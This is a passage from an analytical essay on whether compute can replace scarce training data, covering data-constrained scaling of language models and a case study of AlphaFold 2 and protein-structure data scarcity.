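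They repeated the work with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens to see whether the advantage grows or shrinks. For each recipe, they fitted a curve of the form E + A/U^α to the lowest loss at each dataset size. The exponents α were between 0.23 and 0.24, and the limits E were between 1.89 and 1.96. If two recipes have the same exponent and limit, switching from one to the other has the same effect as multiplying the data U by a constant k. At k = 5.17, the part of the loss that more data could remove falls by about a third, and adding more compute doesn't reduce it further. This is fairly direct evidence that ensembles multiply data and don't raise σ, although four dataset sizes over an eightfold range can't rule out a slow drift in k.

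Searching for the best weight decay is impractical on a training run that costs millions of dollars. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) instead tuned small runs at 110 combinations of dataset size, model size and epochs, and fitted rules for larger runs. By their rule, doubling the number of epochs raises the best weight decay by about 58%, and doubling the unique data lowers it by about 45%.

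They then trained on 100 million tokens with budgets of up to 10²⁰ operations, 12 times the largest budget used to fit the rules. A recipe with fixed settings and no ensembles reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at about 10¹⁹ operations and got worse with more compute. The new recipe reached 3.27 at 10¹⁹ and just under 3.20 at 10²⁰. A dataset of 100 million tokens starts to limit a single pass at about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations, so compute was still helping at more than 30,000 times that budget. This is strong evidence that extra compute stopped helping in earlier studies largely because of the training settings.

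But the last tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by only about 0.07. The fitted law also limits how much ensembles can add. Its ensemble term depends on 1 − 1/M, where M is the number of models, so the first few models bring most of the gain.

Baron and colleagues also tried the better settings without ensembles, and at the largest budgets the loss began to rise again. This result casts some doubt on the limit of 3.43 in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, because that limit assumes that loss keeps falling as a single model grows. The measured gains from ensembles don't depend on that assumption.

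By their rule of thumb, a second model becomes worthwhile at about 1.4 × 10⁴ × U^1.9 operations, where U is the number of tokens in the dataset. For 100 billion tokens that is about 10²⁵ operations, but this extrapolates far beyond the largest dataset they used, which had 400 million tokens.

Most of these experiments use web text. *Practical Scaling Laws* tested its law for repeated data on four types of network, across language, vision and scientific problems. Under that law, once data has a price, a developer does best to buy less of it and train for more epochs, as we'd expect if compute can partly replace data.

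### Diffusion models

The language models described so far are autoregressive, which means they predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model is trained on passages with a random share of their tokens hidden, and it predicts those tokens from the text on both sides. The hidden tokens change each epoch, so the same passage provides a somewhat different prediction task. A passage of L tokens can be masked in 2^L ways, but it gives an autoregressive model only L next-token predictions to learn.

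Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 autoregressive models and 100 diffusion models on datasets of 25, 50 and 100 million unique tokens. Autoregressive models did better at low compute, but diffusion models overtook them after many passes through the data. With 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model trained for 50 epochs and the best diffusion model for 500. Fitting the 2023 formula to the diffusion models gave an R* of about 500, compared with about 15 for autoregressive models.

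Taken literally, an R* of 500 limits effective data to about 500 times the unique data. The formula compares repeated data with fresh data for the same kind of model, so this doesn't mean diffusion models are 30 times as data-efficient as autoregressive ones. Diffusion models get less out of fresh data than autoregressive models do. In single-epoch studies, they needed up to 16 times as much compute to match an autoregressive model.

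A direct comparison gives a smaller number. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models with a billion parameters on 96 billion tokens, counting repeats, and varied how many of those tokens were unique. A diffusion model with 500 million unique tokens did about as well as an autoregressive one with 1.5 billion. The diffusion model was still improving when training ended, so they put its advantage at more than threefold. They also trained larger models of both kinds, with 1.7 billion parameters each, for about 150 epochs on 10 billion tokens of Python code, and the diffusion model again overtook the autoregressive one.

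Researchers disagree about why diffusion models have this advantage. Ni and colleagues attribute it to predicting tokens in any order, doing more computation per token, and the random gaps in the input. They report that adding noise to an autoregressive model helps but doesn't eliminate the advantage. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) instead attributes most of the advantage to token dropout, the random removal of tokens from the input, and finds that autoregressive models with dropout and weight decay match or beat diffusion models.

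The critics have a good case, at least against the first study. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained every model with a weight decay of 0.1, which *Pre-training under infinite compute* found much too weak for repeated data. Part of the advantage they measured for diffusion models probably comes from comparing them with badly regularised autoregressive models. Whether or not the critics are right, the gain comes from getting more out of each example, so it is another multiplier. Diffusion models still eventually overfit if the dataset is small enough.

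Ni and colleagues found that a model's loss on held-out text could rise while its scores on practical tasks held up or improved, because overconfident mistakes raise loss sharply. Studies of repeated data that use loss to estimate where more compute stops helping, like Chai and Xiong's, may therefore put that point too low for someone who cares about task scores.

### Text from other models and other fields

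One possible way around a shortage of data is to train on text generated by a language model, which can produce an unlimited amount. A standard objection from information theory is that if the model has learned only from a given dataset, its text can't contain more information about the world than that dataset did. Several studies have also found that models trained on generated text can get worse.

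Yet *Pre-training under infinite compute* found that generated text can help even without outside information. The researchers trained a 300-million-parameter model, had it generate text, and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The second model beat the first by a wide margin and roughly matched the estimated limit for a single model of any size. When an ensemble of eight models generated the text, a single small model trained on the mixture reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best small model trained in the ordinary way.

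These results are consistent with the objection. The dataset contained information that the first training run didn't extract, and the second run extracted more of it. Generated text of this kind multiplies effective data, but what remains to be learned from the original tokens limits the size of the multiplier.

When a stronger model rephrases or explains a small dataset, however, the text it adds also draws on the other data it was trained on. In *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, a model kept improving on 10 billion original tokens because its training text included added explanations. If the model that wrote those explanations was trained on far more than 10 billion tokens, some of that knowledge passed into the new model, and the result doesn't show how much compute alone can do. To classify a synthetic dataset, we need to know what the model that generated it was trained on.

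Outside information can also come from related data. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of their text with Python code and found no decline on language tasks. They expect that doubling a dataset with code and then training for four epochs would be as good as having eight times as much text. Compute accounts for only a factor of four in that gain, since the doubling comes from new data.

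*Pre-training under infinite compute* further trained Llama 3.2 3B, a language model from Meta, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. With repeated data and an ensemble of eight models, the average score on three mathematics tests was 40.6%, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. Compute seems to have replaced about 95% of the data, but Llama had already been trained on a large amount of general text. Some of the gain also came from better training settings, which were improved for the smaller dataset but left at standard values for the larger one. The better settings raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8% without an ensemble.

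A multiplier depends only on what the developer does with the dataset, so developers can use it even in a field with no related data. The gain from outside information adds to U and depends on how much the source contains about the field.

### Problems that a program can check

In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts at a task, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes successful attempts more likely. If a program can grade the attempts, for example by running code or checking a proof, the developer needs problems and a checker but no worked solutions. Each new attempt uses compute and produces a new training signal.

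Board games are the clearest case of compute replacing data. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games. In a CES model, performance can be above zero with no data only if σ is above 1. By that criterion, compute and records of human games are gross substitutes for this task. AlphaZero's information came from the rules, which determine the legal moves and the winner of every game exactly and take very little compute to apply.

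Language tasks are harder to learn without data. A model with random parameters produces random tokens and would practically never write a correct proof, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. Developers therefore start from a model that has already been trained on text. Practice can then replace some of the worked solutions they would otherwise collect, but they still need some text.

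A pass-or-fail grade also carries little information. If the model succeeds half the time, each grade carries one bit. At a success rate of 1%, a grade carries 0.08 bits on average, and at 0.1%, about 0.01. Compute therefore yields information quickly on problems of medium difficulty and very slowly on problems the model almost never solves. How many text tokens one attempt can replace is hard to define, because it depends on the model's current ability and on the problem.

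How a model's attempts are graded matters more than how many it makes. If grading is exact and takes little compute, a developer can keep turning compute into new information. If every grade requires a laboratory measurement, grades are as scarce as the original data, even though attempts are easy to generate. A learned model can do the grading instead, but it is limited by its own training data, and a model trained against it can learn to exploit its errors.

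The table compares the methods. The gains from regularisation, ensembles and diffusion are measured against an ordinary autoregressive recipe that already repeats its data, so they shouldn't be multiplied by the 16-fold ceiling on repetition.

| Method | Effect | Gain | Scale tested | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (Muennighoff and colleagues) | multiplies data | four epochs nearly as good as fresh data | up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens | 16.4 times the unique data; too many passes can raise the loss |
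| Tuned regularisation (*Pre-training under infinite compute*) | multiplies data | 2.1 times measured, 2.3 times extrapolated | 200 million to 1.6 billion unique tokens | loss of 3.43 on 200 million tokens |
| Regularisation and ensembles (same study) | multiplies data | 3.75 times measured, 5.2 times extrapolated | 200 million to 1.6 billion unique tokens | loss of 3.17 on 200 million tokens |
| Settings adjusted to scale, with ensembles (Baron and colleagues) | multiplies data | loss lower by more than 0.15 | 100 million unique tokens, 10²⁰ operations | each added model helps less |
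| Diffusion models (Ni and colleagues) | multiplies data; critics credit dropout | about 3 times | up to 8 billion parameters; 10 billion unique tokens in the largest run | more compute needed; overfitting comes later but still comes |
| Text from a model trained on the same data (*Pre-training under infinite compute*) | multiplies data | loss of 3.36, down from 3.57 | 200 million unique tokens, 300 million parameters | information in the original data |
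| Code added to text (Muennighoff and colleagues) | adds outside information | about 2 times | 84 billion training tokens | performance drops when code exceeds about half |
| Text from a stronger model | adds outside information | depends on the stronger model | 10 billion original tokens in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* | what the stronger model knows about the field |
| Practice with an exact checker | adds outside information; σ above 1 in board games | replaces human games entirely | chess, shogi and Go | needs a cheap, reliable checker and some early successes |

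## Protein structure as a worked case of scarce data

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson use protein folding as their example of a field short of data. But two years before their paper came out, DeepMind's deep-learning system AlphaFold 2 was already predicting most protein structures about as accurately as experiments can. They cite AlphaFold 2 as a sign that deep learning is spreading through science, but don't discuss how it became so accurate with so few examples.

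Besides protein structures, AlphaFold 2 uses the sequences of related proteins, which are plentiful. Its designers also built much of what they knew about protein geometry into the network. Its success is therefore weak evidence that compute can replace scarce data. The experiments that bear most directly on σ between compute and structures suggest that it is below 1, but they can't give a reliable estimate.

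### The supply of structures and sequences

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. Biologists call each link in the chain a residue, and the order of the links is the protein's sequence. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, its structure, which helps explain what the protein does and which molecules can bind to it. Researchers can read sequences cheaply from DNA, but finding a structure requires an experiment, usually X-ray crystallography or cryo-electron microscopy, which can take months or years.

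Researchers deposit the protein structures they determine by experiment in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports about 130,000 unique structures since the 1970s, while sequence databases hold hundreds of millions of proteins. Fewer than 0.1% of known sequences have an experimental structure. Coverage is higher for the proteins that scientists study most, but still low. In SwissProt, a curated database of 570,000 proteins, 8% had an experimental structure before AlphaFold 2. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) reports that experimental structures covered 17% of the residues in human proteins.

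Many of these structures are near-copies of each other. *OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt AlphaFold 2's training set and found about 640,000 structures in the archive, only 132,000 of them unique. Even the unique ones share a small number of shapes. CATH, a classification of protein domains (the compact units that make up a protein), sorts about 440,000 domains into 1,385 topologies, or overall folds, and groups those into 42 broader architectures. DeepMind reduced the effect of near-copies by grouping similar sequences and sampling each member of a large group less often.

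The growth rate is uncertain because researchers count unique structures differently. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) put the number at around 100,000. Growth from there to Hill and Stein's 130,000 would be about 5% a year. But Ahdritz and colleagues had already counted 132,000 in 2024, so the three counts can't all follow the same rules.

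Protein sequences are far more plentiful than structures. For AlphaFold 2, DeepMind used the Big Fantastic Database (BFD), a collection of 2.2 billion protein sequences that draws partly on DNA from soil and seawater. That is about 17,000 sequences for every unique structure.

Counting structures also overstates the shortage of data. The PDB has about a tenth as many unique structures as ImageNet has training images. But an ImageNet label picks one of 1,000 classes, at most 10 bits of information, while a structure gives the position of nearly every residue. A stretch of 256 residues has 32,640 pairwise distances. These distances are far from independent, but a network can still learn much more from one structure than from one labelled image.

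### How AlphaFold 2 worked with so few structures

Every two years, a competition called CASP tests prediction methods on newly solved structures that haven't been published. In 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), which is less than the width of a carbon atom, about 1.4 ångströms. The next best method's median error was 2.8 ångströms.

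AlphaFold 2 takes as input a multiple sequence alignment, a table with a related protein in each row and a position along the chain in each column. If two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only when the other changes to fit, so columns that vary together suggest which residues are close. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that earlier programs predicted structures from this signal without training on any experimental structures. AlphaFold 2 therefore learns to turn an alignment into a structure, which is easier than learning to fold a protein from its sequence alone.

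Jumper and colleagues tested how much the related sequences matter by running the same trained network on the CASP proteins with fewer databases to search. They scored the results by GDT, which runs from 0 to 100 and roughly measures the share of residues in the right place. Accuracy fell by 0.4 points without BFD, by 0.7 without MGnify, a second large database, and by 6.1 without both. Each database can mostly replace the other, so the loss from removing both is over five times the sum of the separate losses. Accuracy hardly changed for most proteins, but fell by more than 20 points for a few.

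Accuracy drops substantially when an alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, and sequences beyond about 100 add little. A protein with few known relatives is therefore short of data even though protein sequences are plentiful overall.

The CES model of the 2022 paper does not include this kind of data. Its D is the data available for training, but the database test changed only the data the network could look up when making a prediction. AlphaFold 2 also uses sequences in training. Besides learning from structures, it learns to fill in hidden parts of the alignment, which requires no structure. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, a 2021 blog post, the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who later worked on OpenFold, judged this task critical for proteins with few relatives. The benefit disappears when there is only a single sequence.

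Geometry built into AlphaFold 2 also reduces what it has to learn from examples. The network keeps a record for every pair of residues, and the distances in those records have to be consistent, since no side of a triangle can be longer than the other two combined. It updates each pair's record using the records of the two other pairs that complete a triangle with it. This makes the triangle rule easier to learn, although the design doesn't enforce it.

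It is hard to tell how much any one geometric part contributes. A later stage of the network works on residues directly in three-dimensional space, and many researchers expected it to be essential. AlQuraishi was surprised that removing this stage hardly lowered accuracy as long as the network still ran repeatedly on its own output, a step called recycling. Removing both the stage and recycling lowered accuracy considerably. He thought removing only recycling made almost no difference, but a reader of his post replied that it lowered accuracy a lot. The results suggest that repeated computation can replace some built-in geometry, but they don't show whether it can replace structures in the training data.

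DeepMind also made extra training examples from sequences alone. Jumper and colleagues trained a first network and used it to predict the structures of 355,993 varied sequences. They masked out or discarded low-confidence predictions, then trained a new network from scratch, taking 75% of its examples from the predictions and 25% from the PDB. They report that training only on the PDB already gave high accuracy, and that adding the predictions improved it considerably.

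The second network could learn from the first network's predictions because it was trained on a harder version of the task. The first network had full alignments, while the second had to reproduce the same structures from cropped proteins and thinned-out alignments. The method added hundreds of thousands of sequences with no known structure, but no new measurements of structures. It therefore got more out of the existing structures and also brought in outside data.

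The predictions also reduced repetition. Training used about 10 million examples. If all of them had come from the 132,000 experimental structures, training would have used each one about 76 times on average. With the mixture, it used each experimental or predicted structure about 20 times.

We can estimate the training compute from the hardware. Jumper and colleagues used 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips for about 11 days. Each core has a peak speed of about 61 trillion operations a second. If training ran at 30% of that speed, as Besiroglu and colleagues assumed for vision models, it took about 2 × 10²¹ operations, less than 0.5% of the compute used to train Chinchilla.

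The approximation C = 6ND underestimates the compute used in the main stage of AlphaFold 2's training by a factor of roughly a thousand. The network has roughly 100 million parameters, and this stage covered about 2.6 billion residues, so the formula gives about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. The true figure is much higher because the network does calculations for every pair of residues, processes many aligned sequences and runs several times on each protein. Its developers used compute to do more work on each example, an option that the scaling laws for language models leave out. We therefore can't use those laws to calculate how many structures would be optimal for AlphaFold 2's compute budget, and finding out would require experiments.

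DeepMind also did not rely on unusual amounts of compute. AlQuraishi had expected it to use brute force but concluded that careful engineering had made that unnecessary. For the 2020 competition, DeepMind ran the core of the network several times per protein with different samples of the alignment. It later found that skipping this step made predictions eight times faster with about the same accuracy.

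### What happens with fewer structures

OpenFold is a public reimplementation of AlphaFold 2 that other researchers can train. It matches the original, with a mean lDDT of 0.911 compared with 0.913 on nearly 200 recently solved proteins. lDDT runs from 0 to 1 and measures what fraction of the distances between nearby atoms a prediction gets right. Ahdritz and colleagues used OpenFold to find out how many structures the design needs to train on.

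They trained the network on random samples of 17,000, 10,000, 5,000, 2,500, 2,000 and 1,000 protein chains, for at least 7,000 steps each. They left out AlphaFold's predicted structures, because those would have given the network information from the full dataset. With 10,000 chains, the network scored over 0.81 after 7,000 steps. With all the data, it peaked at 0.83 after 20,000 steps. Even with 1,000 chains, less than 1% of the data, it reached 0.64.

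The first version of AlphaFold was trained on over 100,000 protein chains and had a median score of 0.62 at CASP in 2018. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore call the AlphaFold 2 design 100 times more data-efficient. This factor is approximate because the two scores come from different sets of proteins, but the improvement is clearly large. In the CES model, such a design improvement has the same effect as multiplying the amount of data.

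If OpenFold used batches of 128 proteins, as AlphaFold 2 did, then 7,000 steps meant about 90 passes through the 10,000-chain sample but only 7 through the full set. The formula that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted to text would then give the full set almost five times as much effective data. Yet models trained on the two sets had nearly equal scores after 7,000 steps. Repeated proteins may stay useful longer than repeated text because each pass shows a different crop, or a short run may be unable to make use of the extra structures.

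The second explanation weakens Ahdritz and colleagues' argument that AlphaFold 2 "is hardly constrained by the size or diversity of the PDB" and their suggestion to build larger versions. Their main training run lasted over 80,000 steps, so by comparison the experiment tested small datasets at a small compute budget, where we'd expect a shortage of data to matter least. As with the developer who had a trillion tokens of text, 10,000 protein chains could be nearly enough at one budget and still limit the gain from the next tenfold increase in compute. The experiment doesn't show whether 10,000 chains would be enough to reach 0.91 with full training.

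The variety of the structures matters as well as their number. Ahdritz and colleagues also removed whole topologies from the training data and tested the resulting models on the same recently solved proteins. A model trained on about 2,000 chains from 5% of the topologies scored 0.567, while one trained on 1,000 random chains scored 0.64. Some measure of distinct folds would therefore define unique data (U) better for this field than the number of structures does.

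These runs also allow a rough test of σ. In a CES model with compute fixed, as data gets scarcer, the percentage gain from 1% more data grows if σ is below 1, stays constant if σ is 1, and shrinks if σ is above 1. The table converts each score s into odds, s/(1 − s), the measure used in the 2022 regressions.

| Topologies used in training | Score (lDDT) | Odds | Gain in odds from 1% more topologies, between this row and the one above |
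|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.806 | 4.15 | |
| 50% | 0.786 | 3.67 | 0.18% |
| 10% | 0.678 | 2.11 | 0.35% |
| 5% | 0.567 | 1.31 | 0.69% |

The gain rises steadily as topologies get scarcer, as expected if σ between structures and compute is below 1. It also rises if we use the raw score or the inverse of the error instead of the odds. Part of the last increase comes from the drop in the number of chains, from about 6,400 to 2,000. Per 1% of chains, that gain is about 0.4%.

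The evidence is still thin. When Ahdritz and colleagues removed whole architectures, the corresponding gains of 0.27%, 0.40% and 0.25% didn't rise steadily. The smallest of those training sets contained a single architecture, and results in the low-data runs varied with the random starting point. The test also varies only one input, so it depends on the CES formula being right. Nobody could use it to distinguish a σ of 0.5 from 0.8.

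A comparison at full training length is also consistent with structures being a weak constraint so far. *OpenProteinSet*, a paper on OpenFold's training data, describes a run on structures released up to December 2021, more than three years after AlphaFold 2's cutoff. OpenFold scored 73.8 GDT on 90 domains from the next CASP, held in 2022, and AlphaFold 2 scored 74.6. The extra structures didn't visibly help, but at 5% growth a year there would have been only about a fifth more of them. If 1% more data raises the odds by 0.2%, that would add less than one point, which is too small to detect when each score is uncertain by about five.

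### New folds, alternative shapes and complexes

AlphaFold 2's best-known scores come from single proteins with many relatives. It can be less accurate on other problems, most of which have fewer examples in the PDB.

AlphaFold 2 and OpenFold predict unfamiliar structures better than one might expect. Jumper and colleagues tested AlphaFold 2 on 3,144 recently solved chains that had no close match in the training data and found a median error of 1.46 ångströms, about the width of a carbon atom. OpenFold models trained almost entirely on either helices or flat sheets scored above 0.7 on domains that contain both, as most proteins do. Ahdritz and colleagues concluded that the network learns mainly from local patterns, which recur across many folds. This would help explain why it can learn so much from a thousand proteins.

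The same models did worse on the structural element that was rare in their training data. The model trained on helices accurately predicted the structure of a helical protein from rice. For a human protein made almost entirely of sheets, it failed to predict proper sheets and wrongly predicted a small helix in one part. The model trained on sheets had trouble with helices instead.

Fold-switching proteins are even harder to predict because they rearrange part of their structure in response to signals in the cell, so one sequence has two correct structures. AlphaFold 2 sometimes predicts both, but it may be reproducing structures from its training data. *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations* (Schafer and Porter, 2025) examines this possibility with CFold, a version of the network trained on a more limited set of structures.

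CFold's training data left out the alternative shapes of proteins. According to *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026), CFold predicted 57% of those alternatives correctly, mostly small or moderate changes such as a domain turning relative to its neighbour. It systematically failed on fold-switching proteins whose second shape was absent from its training data. The article reports similar weaknesses in a diffusion model and in a method based on masked sequences. Since different kinds of networks share these weaknesses, a shortage of examples is a more likely cause than a flaw in AlphaFold 2's design.

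A protein complex is several chains that fit together. AlphaFold 2 is much weaker on a protein that gets its shape mostly from contact with different chains. DeepMind later retrained the network on structures of complexes, and the result, AlphaFold-Multimer, became the best available method for predicting them. That improvement came from suitable training data, so it is little evidence of what compute could have done with single chains alone.

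RNA is a better example of real scarcity, because the PDB has only 1,664 RNA structures, according to Ahdritz and colleagues. RNA sequences also contain signals from related positions, so the same approach might work for RNA. But the researchers caution that no one has shown that AlphaFold 2's design works on problems without such signals.

Drug molecules pose a different problem because AlphaFold 2 doesn't take them as input. It can sometimes predict the shape of a protein bound to a common partner molecule, but only because such shapes appear in the PDB. DeepMind redesigned the network for AlphaFold 3 partly to handle many kinds of molecules. Abramson and colleagues (2024) cut the part that processes alignments to four blocks, whereas AlphaFold 2's main stage has 48. They found that a simpler treatment of alignments sufficed, though the system may still need related sequences.

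### Larger models trained on sequences

Protein language models are the closest thing to a test of what more compute does when the number of structures is fixed. Developers train them to fill in hidden residues in sequences, without showing them any structures. The largest version of Meta's ESM-2 has 15 billion parameters. That is about 100 times as many as AlphaFold 2, according to *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2 are changing structural biology*.

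ESMFold combines ESM-2 with a smaller network that produces the structure. It needs only the protein's own sequence, not an alignment, but it still relies on information about related proteins. *Recent Progress of Protein Tertiary Structure Prediction* explains that alignment methods retrieve this information from a database, whereas a language model stores it in its parameters during training. This requires a much larger model but avoids a search for related proteins at each prediction. ESMFold is 10 to 100 times faster than AlphaFold 2 and similar methods, according to *Cutting-edge deep-learning based tools for metagenomic research* (2025), but less accurate than AlphaFold 2.

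*AlphaFold2 in biomedical research* reports that ESMFold's accuracy rose with the size of its language model. More compute thus improved predictions without new experiments. The extra compute went into learning from tens of millions of sequences, so the result shows that compute is useful when structures are scarce but sequences are plentiful. In a field without such a second source of data, a larger model would have nothing comparable to learn from.

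The same review reports that ESMFold is less accurate on proteins whose residues ESM-2 predicts poorly. These are likely to include proteins with few known relatives, on which AlphaFold 2 also does poorly. A larger model doesn't help much when there is little evolutionary information for it to store. ESMFold is also weaker than AlphaFold 2 on complexes, and *Balancing speed and precision in protein folding* (2026) notes that neither ESMFold nor OmegaFold, a similar system with a 670-million-parameter language model, supports them.

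Predicted structures complicate the comparison further. *Structural Modeling of Nanobodies* reports that ESMFold was trained on experimental structures and about 13 million high-confidence AlphaFold predictions. There are roughly 100 times as many of these predictions as unique structures in the PDB. Because AlphaFold made them from alignments, they gave ESMFold information from related sequences in the form of structures. They contain no new measurements and can pass on AlphaFold's errors. To measure their contribution, researchers would have to train ESMFold with and without them at the same language-model size.

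Training on plentiful sequences can get around a shortage of protein structures, but the largest models may run short of sequences too. ESM-2 trained on about 65 million sequences, or some 20 billion residues at around 300 per sequence. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 15 billion parameters would need 300 billion, so it was heavily data-limited by the standards of text. That rule comes from English text and may not suit proteins. Larger collections also exist. BFD's 2.2 billion sequences would come to several hundred billion residues, though many of the sequences are close relatives.

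### What the case implies for the elasticity of substitution

Structures are the scarce input here, while sequences are scarce only for some protein families and perhaps for the largest language models. A production function therefore needs at least structures, sequences and compute as inputs. The 2022 paper's claim depends on the σ between compute and structures with sequences held fixed. If developers add sequences whenever they add compute, as they did with ESM-2, compute will appear to replace structures better than it does.

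OpenFold's main training run shows how accuracy rose with compute on a fixed dataset. The network reached about 90% of its final accuracy after 1,500 GPU-hours, 95% after 2,500, and its final accuracy by about 50,000. If we take the final score as 0.91, then between 2,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, a 1% increase in compute raised the odds by about 0.15% on average. The 2022 regressions gave almost the same figure, 0.145, for the two vision tasks.

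That agreement gives some support to Besiroglu and colleagues' view that their result might generalise, but it may be a coincidence. The numbers come from different points in one run, not from separate runs with the best settings for each budget, and lDDT is a different kind of measure from image-classification accuracy. According to the figure's caption, the scores are averages over the training set, so they may overstate how well the network would do on new proteins.

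The gain from compute also fell sharply during the run. Between 1,500 and 2,500 hours, a 1% increase in compute raised the odds by about 0.7%. In a CES model with fixed data, a falling compute elasticity means σ is below 1, which agrees with the results for topologies. But the fall adds only weak evidence, because networks usually improve fast at first and slowly later, even with plenty of data.

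A high σ has less support. If σ were high, more compute would keep producing large gains on the same structures and sequences, and none of these results shows that. The large gains came from using related sequences and from better network design. The 2022 paper's first reply to scarce data was that developers can train larger models instead. AlphaFold 2 is a poor example of that because it is small by the standards of language models.

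Estimating σ would need runs that vary compute and structures independently. OpenFold's experiment comes closest, because it recorded accuracy throughout training for each sample size. But it used one model size and trained only briefly on the samples. The most useful extension would be to train networks of two sizes on 10,000 chains and on the full set, with the same alignments and no predicted structures, until accuracy stops improving. If the networks trained on 10,000 chains levelled off at much lower accuracy than those trained on the full set, and the larger size didn't help, σ would be low and the shortage of structures would be limiting accuracy. If the larger network trained on 10,000 chains matched those trained on the full set, compute could replace more of the missing structures than the present evidence suggests.

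## Whether investment ends a data shortage

The second reply in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* is that a data shortage may limit the return to compute today but matter little in the long run, because important fields should attract investment in data. This is only partly convincing. A shortage makes data more valuable, but people will produce more only if they can do so at a reasonable cost and benefit from it. In structural biology, the paper's own example, investment has made protein sequences abundant but left protein structures scarce.

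### How a shortage changes the value of data

In the CES model, one more unit of data is worth (ζ/η) × (C/D)^(1/σ) units of compute. When compute grows tenfold and data stays fixed, this value rises about 22-fold if σ is 0.74, the most that Hoffmann's law allows for compute and unique data. It rises 100-fold if σ is 0.5, but only about threefold if σ is 2. The best argument for the paper's reply is therefore that the incentive to shift spending from compute to data is strongest when compute is a poor substitute for data, which is when a shortage does the most harm.

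But most of that increase comes from compute losing value. In the earlier example with 10 units of data, raising compute from 100 units to 1,000 raises the marginal product of data by only 19% at σ = 0.5, and roughly doubles it at σ = 0.74. A developer who pays for both inputs therefore has a strong reason to move money from compute to data, but a laboratory that prices its data by what it adds to performance sees that price rise much less.

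Even a developer who can buy as much data as they like doesn't fully escape the problem. Suppose they spend equally on compute and data, then compute becomes ten times cheaper while the price of data and the total budget stay the same. With constant returns to scale, the developer's best response is as follows.

| σ between compute and data | Compute bought, relative to before | Data bought, relative to before | Share of budget spent on data | Compute elasticity (0.50 before) |
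|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.8 times | 1.5 times | 76% | 0.24 |
| 0.74 | 7.1 times | 1.3 times | 65% | 0.35 |
| 1 | 10 times | unchanged | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 18 times | 0.2 times | 9% | 0.91 |

When compute and data are gross complements, the developer buys more data and spends a larger share of the budget on it, yet the compute elasticity still falls. The elasticity would stay at 0.50 only if data became cheaper as fast as compute does. Investment can therefore end a shortage in the sense that matters for the 2022 paper only by lowering the cost of measurement, not by buying more data at today's prices.

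### The cost and time of a measurement

*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) puts the cost of determining one protein structure at roughly $100,000 to $300,000. A team has to copy the gene, get cells to produce the protein, purify it and take it through an experiment, and many attempts fail. From 2000 to 2017, the Protein Structure Initiative tried to determine structures on an industrial scale. It chose targets from large protein families that had no known structure, which is close to what a designer of training data would want. Fewer than 3% of its targets ended up in the Protein Data Bank, and each structure cost about $66,000 to $138,000.

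At $100,000 per structure, doubling the archive's 130,000 or so unique structures would cost $13 billion. DeepMind's protein-folding system reportedly used millions of dollars' worth of computing, according to the 2022 paper. If the computing cost $5 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, 1% more compute would have cost $50,000, while 1% more structures would have cost $130 million. A developer who had to pay for the structures would have bought compute instead, unless 1% more structures improved the system at least 2,600 times as much as 1% more compute.

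DeepMind didn't face that choice, because the archive is free. Biologists had already determined the structures for other reasons, such as understanding a disease or designing a drug. Those reasons can justify an experiment that would never be worth running just for training data, so the supply of structures depends mostly on what biologists want to know.

Money also can't remove all of the delay. Hill and Stein find that the median time from collecting experimental data to depositing a structure is 11 months, and that the archive releases it a median of 5 months later. Meanwhile, compute for the largest image-classification models studied in the 2022 paper doubled about every 9 months (confidence interval 2 to 34 months). At that rate, compute would grow about 3.5-fold in the 16 months between an experiment and the release of its result.

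Protein structures can be determined in parallel, since a thousand laboratories can study a thousand proteins at once. Some other experiments have to be done in order, because each result determines what to try next. Others take a fixed time, and enrolling more patients doesn't shorten a trial that follows them for five years. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, name experiments and clinical trials as stages that could hold back scientific output for a long time, even if AI speeds up the rest. They stress that AI needs complementary investments, including training for scientists and new ways of organising research.

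How much a slow stage matters depends on how well the other stages can make up for it. Agrawal and colleagues multiply the productivity of four stages: asking questions, generating ideas, designing experiments and testing. In that formula, a tenfold improvement in design raises output tenfold even if testing doesn't improve at all, so slow testing lowers output without capping it. They also quote a more pessimistic calculation by the economist Chad Jones, in which automating all cognitive labour, about a third of the economy, would raise output by only 50%. The CES ceiling gives the same result with a share of one third for cognitive labour and a σ of 0.5 between it and everything else. Data would limit AI in the same way if measurement stayed slow and compute were a poor substitute for it.

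### Who gains from producing data

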